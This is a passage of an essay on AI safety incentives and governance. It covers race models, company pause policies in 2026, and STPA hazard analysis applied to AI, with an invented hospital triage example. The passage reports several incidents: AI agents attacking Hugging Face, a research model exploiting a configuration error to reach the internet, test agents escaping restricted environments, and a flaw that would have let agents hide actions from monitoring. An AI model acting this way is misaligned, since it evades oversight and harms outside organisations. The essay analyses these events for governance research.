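Here B is the benefit to other people and H is the harm to them.

Suppose the developer values everything they could lose at $10 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing it costs them $10,000 on average, which is trivial beside a gain of $1 billion. For society, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. The system could still pass the social test if it brought other people about $79 billion in benefits, or if it cured a disease that would otherwise kill more than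 8,000 people. But the private rule doesn't require the developer to check whether the system would do either.

With these figures and no benefit to others, the social rule forbids any risk above about one in 80 million, while the private rule allows any risk up to one in ten. This difference matters more than Krueger's original number, because a thousand independent deployments at one in a million would add up to only a 0.1% chance of extinction. His prediction that everyone would die very quickly therefore requires either far more deployments or far bigger risks. At the one-in-ten risk that the private rule allows, seven deployments would make extinction more likely than not.

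The outcome depends on the least careful developer, even though most developers presumably care about other people's lives and any who gave those lives full weight would follow the social rule without being told to. If 20 companies could each deploy such a system, and each independently had a 10% chance of deciding to, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did.

Governments often deal with externalities by making the responsible party pay for the damage afterwards. That can't work for extinction, and it works poorly for any disaster that costs more than the developer is worth. To change the developer's decision, an institution therefore has to act before deployment.

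### Why partly reliable systems are the most dangerous

Krueger also argued that progress in alignment can make things worse before it makes them better, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, since it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. But the system still makes mistakes, and its developers still don't know how it works.

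Making an AI agent better aligned can increase the total damage it does, because customers use it more. For example, if an agent that manages computer networks made a dangerous mistake in one task out of ten, nobody would buy it and it would do no harm. If a second version failed once in 10,000 tasks and customers gave it a billion tasks, it would make about 100,000 dangerous mistakes. A third version that failed once in a billion tasks would make only about ten, even if customers gave it 10 billion tasks.

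Casper's argument from the Jevons paradox was similar, but Krueger's ditch has a far side, so Krueger's argument could be a reason to do alignment research faster and cross the ditch sooner. But a developer may not know when a system has reached the other side, because the second version would look excellent in any test of a few hundred tasks. Krueger dislikes the common phrase "alignment tax" for this reason. It suggests that a developer can put in a fixed amount of extra effort and then have an aligned system, when much of the effort goes into finding out whether the system is safe.

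Human oversight also slows companies down, and Krueger expects them to lose more by waiting for people as AI gets faster. Colleagues now take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while a system that feeds its output straight back into its own development could take milliseconds. He concluded that humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

### A race between rational teams

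Besides the externality, competition gives developers a second incentive to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

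A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut brings an expected benefit of εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The benefit and the cost are equal when

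s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where a team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winning team. When teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how bad each thinks a rival's victory would be, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster), and μ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams had half as much enmity, both would choose complete safety.

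The model's results change when teams know more. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice the advantage from skipping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster when μ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
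| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all make disaster more likely in these cases. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Adding teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

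Any team in this model can choose complete safety, so the technical problem is in that sense already solved, yet rational teams still cause disasters. Technical research also has a role in the model. A high μ means that a team gains little by skipping precautions, and a higher μ lowers the risk in every version of the model. Alignment researchers who make precautions less burdensome are trying to raise μ, while people who negotiate mergers are trying to lower n and those who build trust between companies are trying to lower e.

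The model leaves out regulators, reputations and second prizes, and its teams choose only once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about behaviour in a similar race. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development, and the opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round also mattered. These findings are exploratory and come from a short, simplified game. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tests the effect of competition but not of the externality.

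In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Krueger and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had classed unsafe development races as a social condition that makes technical accidents more likely. One such accident would be releasing a powerful system without noticing that it is misaligned. Even teams that understand the alignment problem may take resources away from safety to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder to cooperate on safety. It also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

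### How much faster a race makes companies go

The economist Li Gan (2026) models the externality and the race together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, and the company that arrives first is more likely to win the commercial prize. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so slower development is usually less dangerous.

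In Gan's baseline, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

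The externality by itself explains surprisingly little of the racing speed. Without a contest, each company would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The assumed racing speed implies that companies reject months of delay that would reduce the hazard by up to 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the difference to the prize.

These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the racing speed and then fitted the strength of the contest to produce it, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces leave unexplained. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share of the extra risk falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the forces.

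The comparison between safety spending and speed is still informative. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The drop is this small partly because of an assumption that half of baseline safety learning needs time but no dedicated computing power. Someone who thinks safety research depends mainly on resources would expect slowing down to help less.

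Gan and Armstrong's group model different kinds of openness, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the group's model, a leader becomes nervous when it knows that a rival is close behind. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once, because sharing everything the leader knows removes its lead and with it the reason to race. Gan accepts that real companies would publish late and keep some research private.

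### Critch's argument that the user determines the effect

Critch later extended the argument from races to alignment research. He claims that whether a technical advance in AI is safe and helps humanity depends on the people and organisations that receive and use it, and he includes advances in safety and alignment.

Like Casper, Critch thinks that better alignment speeds up AI development, because companies use it almost at once to release products sooner and to build better tools for their programmers, who then develop the next system faster. An obedient coding assistant will help a careless team as readily as a careful one. Critch does not assume that faster progress is always bad. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4, because it helped the public understand what was coming. But he argues that a researcher cannot tell whether a technique will help without a "social model",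 an explicit account of who will adopt it, what they want and what they will do with it.

Some readers thought this established too little. One compared it to pointing out that ball bearings are not perfect spheres, which is true but rarely a reason to stop treating them as spheres. Another argued that if the main danger is an AI whose goals nobody specified correctly, work on obedience helps on average even though some people will misuse it, just as a doctor can develop a new anaesthetic without predicting every kidnapper who might use it.

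This objection is right about Critch's general claim. Showing that no research is guaranteed to help does not show that the average project does harm. But any estimate of the average is itself a social model, since it includes guesses about how many users are careful and how much faster everyone will move. The anaesthetist can rely on licensed hospitals and controlled supply. Critch's advice is most useful where nobody has built the equivalent for AI, although he admits that he has no simple method for making these predictions.

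### Casper's comparison with nuclear technology

Casper's essay goes further than Critch's and sets out different priorities for the field. He thinks alignment is enough for safety only if the interaction of many systems and institutions causes no catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence, and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts that either condition will hold. If AI becomes very powerful, either a small coalition will monopolise it or it will spread, and he thinks it is more likely to spread, as previous transformative technologies have. Some of the people who obtain it will then be reckless or malicious.

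Casper compares this with nuclear technology, where engineers have nearly solved the equivalent of the alignment problem. Reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities when their operators want them to. Casper is glad that reactor disasters are rare, but people remain in permanent danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He infers that AI safety will also be a struggle with no end, and he would give priority to government expertise, corporate transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

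The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a technology can do what its users intend and still threaten civilisation, but it is less useful for deciding what to do first. The institutions that restrain nuclear weapons deal with a device that engineers understand and that never decides to launch. Inspectors can also look for uranium and large industrial plants, while anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it. AI may therefore need stronger institutions than nuclear weapons do, and those institutions would have to start with a much poorer understanding of the technology.

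Casper also suspects that a focus on alignment suits the companies that build AI, because it presents the AI as the danger and the companies as the ones to solve the problem. That may explain some of the funding for alignment research, but it doesn't show that the research is mistaken.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of the incentive argument. In September 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

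Anthropic abandoned that commitment on 24 February 2026. The company said in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

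Anthropic still promised to delay under conditions that resemble the result for the leader in Armstrong's race model. It would hold back a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it had clear evidence of a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors' precautions if all of them had strong ones. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous case in the race model.

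Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose, saying that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. A company has reasons to prefer this explanation, since citing pressure from rivals sounds better than citing a wish for revenue. Either motive would fit the incentive argument.

Other parts of the story fit the incentives argument less well. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said the original policy had pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish safety frameworks of this kind. Voluntary rules therefore spread while the cost of compliance was manageable. Anthropic said it had met the standard then in force at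 reasonable cost, but that the next levels might be impossible for one company to meet.

Anthropic also blamed the state of the science. It had expected its capability thresholds to mark clear moments when it could persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models had appeared by the time longer laboratory studies ended. A pledge to stop at a threshold requires a way to tell when a model has crossed it, so people who put technical research first can cite this part of the case as support for their view.

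### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI stopped training twice in the following months while its rivals continued, which suggests that competition still leaves companies a choice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new monitoring increased the computing power used to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

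In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws they used. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

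Outsiders could only partly check this work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

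These pauses refute the claim that a company in a race can never stop alone. They are weaker evidence against Krueger's argument, because his private rule can explain them. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. The harm had also already happened, so its probability was no longer one in a million. A selfish developer would pause in those circumstances, at least until the leaks stopped.

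Anthropic's later delay is harder to explain that way. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

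The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It did this within two weeks of a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, when it had strong reason to please new investors. Investors do not seem to have objected. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) says that the shares rose by 5% on the day of the announcement, although one day's price in a volatile first fortnight is weak evidence.

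The delay was also limited. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models that same month. It introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, but UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The six-week delay is less than 3% of the 51-month gap between racing and the coordinated pace in Gan's illustrative model.

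Amodei does not claim that such steps are enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called for federal law because only law could ensure that everyone complied. He also argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

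Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. When a responsible practice attracts new recruits to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but argues that it only works if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

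Companies in 2026 therefore accepted delays of a few weeks, sometimes without an incident forcing them to, but would not commit to delays of unknown length. This supports a moderate version of the incentive argument. Managers have some freedom to be careful, and it matters who they are. But how careful they can be depends on what their rivals do, and only a rule that covers the rivals can change that.

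### One dangerous transition or a lasting task

Some people who accept all this still reject Casper's conclusion that safety is a permanent institutional task. They expect a critical period of a few decades, followed by a handover to far more capable systems. One reader who made this argument to Casper pointed out that the internet and the spread of democracy had already changed how almost every government works. He wrote that it matters whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the present ones survive.

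The reply is somewhat persuasive against long programmes of reform. If the critical period ends in 20 years, an agency that needs 15 to become competent would be useful for only five. The reply is much less persuasive against institutions in general, because today's companies and governments would manage the transition. They would decide when an AI system is trustworthy enough to take over while competing with one another. A single irreversible handover would make a mistake by these institutions more serious.

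The prediction that greater intelligence will solve coordination problems is also doubtful. The teams in the race model are perfectly rational, and they still cause disasters. In most cases, they do worse when they know more. They lack a way to make binding promises to each other. A trustworthy AI inspector could help them verify an agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

Neither side can show how long the dangerous period will last, which depends heavily on how fast AI changes the world. Casper's precedents are technologies that people operated, so they may be a poor guide to systems that could replace their operators. His opponents have no precedent for the handover they expect.

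### "AI as Normal Technology" and the evidence of rapid progress

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, transforming the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories did not benefit much from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

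On this view, people can remain in control, and there is time to learn from accidents and adapt the rules sector by sector. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to make society resilient to many possible harms, and they are wary of drastic measures that assume superintelligence is close.

The case for speed rests largely on what has happened inside AI companies. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to UNN's summary, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Amodei says current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement and understanding, but may be able to soon. He also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the AI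 Futures Project's example, which Gan borrowed, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best scientists in 18 months.

The figures about code are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. AI companies can adopt AI faster than almost anyone else because they have expert staff, no patients to protect and no factories to rebuild. A hospital may take another decade to trust the same model. Curing most diseases within ten years would contradict the forecast, but that is only a prediction by Amodei, who runs a company that sells the technology.

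METR's finding is more of a problem for them, because AI can speed up AI research without anyone else adopting it. Even so, a doubling is far from an explosion. At twice the speed, 20 years of progress in AI methods would take ten. To fit it into 18 months, research would have to go about 13 times as fast. The important question is whether the speed-up will keep growing as models improve, which one measurement at one company cannot show.

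Slow adoption also protects people less than it may seem to, because AI agents can attack organisations that have not adopted them. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The benefits of AI may take decades to spread through the economy, but some of the dangers arrive as soon as a few companies have built the systems.

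The speed of progress therefore affects which institutions should come first. If progress is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, Casper's programme of building up government expertise and accountability has time to work, and most of it would be worth doing for any powerful technology. If progress is as fast as Amodei expects, much of the programme will come too late, because he thinks political institutions move very slowly. The most urgent measures would then be those that give institutions more time, such as common waiting periods and limits on the largest training runs. Governments would have to agree on these measures before they had built the expertise to judge them well.

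## How a sociotechnical safety analysis is carried out

Institutions need to know where in a system a danger arises before they can control it. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have methods for finding this out, and some AI researchers have borrowed one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with her colleague John Thomas. The analyst lists the outcomes to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls whom, and works out how each decision in the diagram could lead to harm.

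### Accidents in which nothing broke

In older methods of hazard analysis, an engineer divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the results. The engineer treats an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture in a steel tank causes corrosion, which weakens the metal until the tank bursts. Breaking any link in the chain prevents the accident.

The approach works well if components act independently and behave the same way together as they do alone, but software and people often do neither. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which every part worked as specified. In one, ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does.

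The Mars Polar Lander was meant to shut down its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs set off the same sensors, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

In Leveson's accident theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), such accidents are failures of control. Safety depends on constraints, such as "never cut the engines in flight", and an accident happens when the system doesn't enforce them. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a "process model", which is its representation of the state of that process.

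Thomas (2024) describes a lander crash in these terms. The controller received a touchdown signal in mid-air (wrong feedback), registered the craft as landed (wrong process model) and switched off the thrusters (unsafe command). A broken part can also start such a sequence, so the theory includes the older kind of accident, in which a component fails.

The difference matters most when people choose a remedy. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to change the software so that pilots could feel the aircraft stop, rather than to buy stronger pedals or blame the pilots.

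### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas explain the method with the wheel brakes of an airliner. The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the system which losses they find unacceptable. These usually include death and injury, and sometimes a loss of privacy or reputation. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A hazard must be something that designers or operators can influence. The operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot choose the wind direction, so only the release counts as a hazard.

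The second step is to draw the control structure, with the highest authority at the top. For aircraft braking, air traffic controllers instruct the crew, the crew sets the automatic brake controller, and that controller operates the brakes. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. An arrow means that someone can send a command, but the analyst does not assume that anyone will obey it. Drawing the diagram can already expose a problem, such as a manager who has to make a decision but never receives the information needed for it.

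In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give the command when safety requires it. The automatic brakes fail to engage on landing.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. The brakes engage during take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes engage too long after touchdown.
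- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a controller or a dangerous situation. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe command even if a backup exists, because the backup may fail too.

The last step is to find the scenarios behind each unsafe command. For example, if the wheels slide on a wet runway instead of turning, the brake controller could register the aircraft as still in the air and not engage the brakes. In general, feedback can be wrong, misread, ignored, late or lost, or the designers may not have provided any. The decision rule may also be bad, or something may prevent a correct command from taking effect. The designers turn each scenario into a requirement, which they can trace back to the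 loss it is meant to prevent.

### An invented example: the hospital triage assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI assistant in a hospital emergency department reads each new patient's symptoms and rates the patient as "urgent" or "can wait". A nurse reviews every rating and can change it. The assistant gets 5% of cases wrong, and for simplicity every error is an urgent patient rated "can wait". Nurses catch 80% of these errors at a normal workload but only 30% when their caseloads double.

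| Per 10,000 patients | Normal workload | Doubled caseloads |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the assistant | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that nurses catch | 400 | 150 |
| Errors that reach patients | 100 | 350 |

With the same model, 3.5 times as many errors therefore reach patients for every 10,000 seen when the department is busy. If the doubled caseloads mean twice as many patients arrive each week, seven times as many errors reach patients each week.

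In an STPA of this department, the main loss is the death or avoidable injury of a patient. The hazard is that a patient who needs urgent care waits longer than is safe. Managers are at the top of the control structure and decide how many nurses work each shift. The nurses below them decide how soon each patient sees a doctor, and the assistant advises the nurses. The analyst then works through the four kinds of unsafe command for both levels of control.

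| How the command can be unsafe | Nurse corrects a rating | Managers put extra nurses on triage |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse leaves an urgent patient rated "can wait" | Caseloads double and managers add nobody |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The nurse changes a correct "urgent" to "can wait" | Managers take the nurses from a ward that is also short of staff |
| Wrong time or order | The nurse corrects the rating after the patient has already waited too long | The extra nurses arrive hours after the queue has formed |
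| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because a correction happens at one moment | Managers send the nurses home while the queue is still long |

To explain the nurse's missed correction in the first row, the analyst goes through the possible faults in feedback. Leveson and Thomas list one in which a controller receives correct information but ignores it because they are busy with another task. Here the patient's symptoms are on the screen, but the nurse has ten seconds to read them. The analysis therefore now includes workload, which managers control.

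The analyst next asks why managers would fail to add nurses, and finds that they may have no useful feedback. The hospital's software records how often nurses correct the assistant. When caseloads double, corrections fall from 400 to 150 per 10,000 patients, so managers may conclude that the assistant has improved. They would need to know about the errors that nurses missed, which the hospital can discover only by following up patients or re-examining a sample of cases.

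Standard tests of the model would miss all of this. A test on past cases gives an accuracy of 95% regardless of staffing. A fairness audit compares the assistant's error rates for different groups of patients. In a red-team exercise, testers try to provoke failures by giving the assistant strange or misleading symptoms. These tests are useful, but they cover only the model's inputs and outputs, which don't include the nurse's workload.

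STPA gives the hospital a reason to measure the figures of 80% and 30%, perhaps by inserting known errors into simulated shifts, but it would not have produced them by itself. It also does not show that the remedy has to be organisational, because the developer could bring the number of errors on busy days back down to 100 by reducing the assistant's error rate from 5% to about 1.4%. If nurses are very scarce, that may be the better option. But halving the error rate would still leave 175 errors on busy days, compared with 100 for the original assistant when the workload is normal.

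### Applying system safety to AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws seven lessons from Leveson's work for people who build and govern AI. He argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe compared the problems in the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot with real incidents. They concluded that the earlier paper's vocabulary described some of what went wrong, but that a fuller explanation had to include the social setting.

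In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author gathered information differently for each. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the storyboard case involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She then drew nine control diagrams across the three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts.

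The sepsis alert resembles the invented triage assistant. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn clinicians early, and a clinician makes the final decision. One hazard was that the clinician would misdiagnose the baby after trusting the alert too much or misunderstanding it. Rismani and colleagues point out that the model could pass an audit of its accuracy or fairness while this hazard remained.

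They also found that the same software can occupy different places in the control diagram. The alert only gives doctors information if they may ignore it, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. A hospital could therefore change the system's hazards by sending staff a memo, without changing the model.

Most of the method worked for AI with little change, but Rismani and colleagues added a class of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider. In these scenarios, an AI system's safeguards may no longer be adequate after an update or retraining changes its abilities, or after people begin to use it for something new. They collected this and other adaptations into a guideline called PHASE, which they tried out with students.

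Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a much more capable system, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They studied a generic company reconstructed from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers (the safety team, the software engineers and the agent itself), with the company's code at the bottom.

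One of the unsafe commands in the analysis was a stop order issued after the agent had already done harm. The safety team might notice the problem promptly but need several approvals before acting, or the warning might sit in a queue. Both are delays in a design that otherwise works, and testing the agent's behaviour would not reveal them.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they checked whether companies' published safety policies describe a complete system of control. The policies named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Such a person may well exist inside a company, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The second method looks for ways ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. For example, permissions may accumulate while reviewers receive more code than they can read carefully, even though each change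 seems reasonable on its own.

These studies show that STPA can be applied to AI and that it finds plausible hazards that tests of the model would miss, but they do not show that it prevents harm. Rismani and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice.

The evidence from other industries sounds stronger, but Leveson and Thomas, who report it, also invented the method. They say that in every comparison made so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. Their handbook summarises these comparisons without the details a reader would need to judge them.

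### Three layers of evaluation

Once a hazard analysis has identified what to measure, evaluators have to measure it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes doing this at three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test what the AI system produces. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use it. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment once many people use it. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations were at the capability layer.

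The triage assistant's 5% error rate belongs to the capability layer, and the nurses' catch rates of 80% and 30% belong to the human interaction layer. A study at the systemic impact layer might examine whether hospitals across a region employ fewer triage nurses after buying such assistants. Three medical studies from 2025 illustrate research at each layer.

*HealthBench* (2025), by Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, is a capability test made up of 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and a language model graded each tested model's replies against them. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 60%, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. The test can show that one model gives better answers than another, but not how the advice affects patients, because no patient acted on it.

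*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied human interaction at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

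The fall probably happened because doctors who had got used to the software were less watchful without it. But this was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The software was also an image-recognition tool rather than generative AI. If the effect is real, the nurses' 80% catch rate in the triage example could decline as they come to rely on the assistant, even on quiet days.

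One study of systemic impact is *Delving into LLM-assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025), which examined more than 15 million abstracts of medical papers from 2010 to 2024. It used earlier trends to predict how often each word should appear in 2024, then looked for words that appeared far more often, a method similar to the one used to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. It concluded that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. This measures how widely researchers use language models for abstracts. Establishing whether this use has made medical research less reliable would require a separate study.

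Research gets slower and causes get harder to isolate at each successive layer. A developer can rerun a capability test overnight, but the Polish study needed months of real examinations, and a systemic effect may be visible only after millions of people have changed their habits. This is a practical reason why researchers concentrate on capability tests, but the best-measured risks are not necessarily the largest.

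### A risk formula with a term for people and organisations

Some engineers want to include these influences in the calculation of risk itself. The traditional definition describes risk as a list of possible accidents:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ is its likelihood and cᵢ describes its consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, extend it with a term called sociotechnical alignment (STA):

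R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA measures how well an AI system, its human operators and the organisation around them fit together. Its value is above 0 and at most 2, where 1 leaves the risk unchanged, lower values reduce it and higher values increase it. The technical component includes whether operators can find out what the AI does and where its limits are. The human component covers operators' competence and their trust in the system, and the organisational component covers training and safety culture. STA can fall below 1 only if all three components are in good order.

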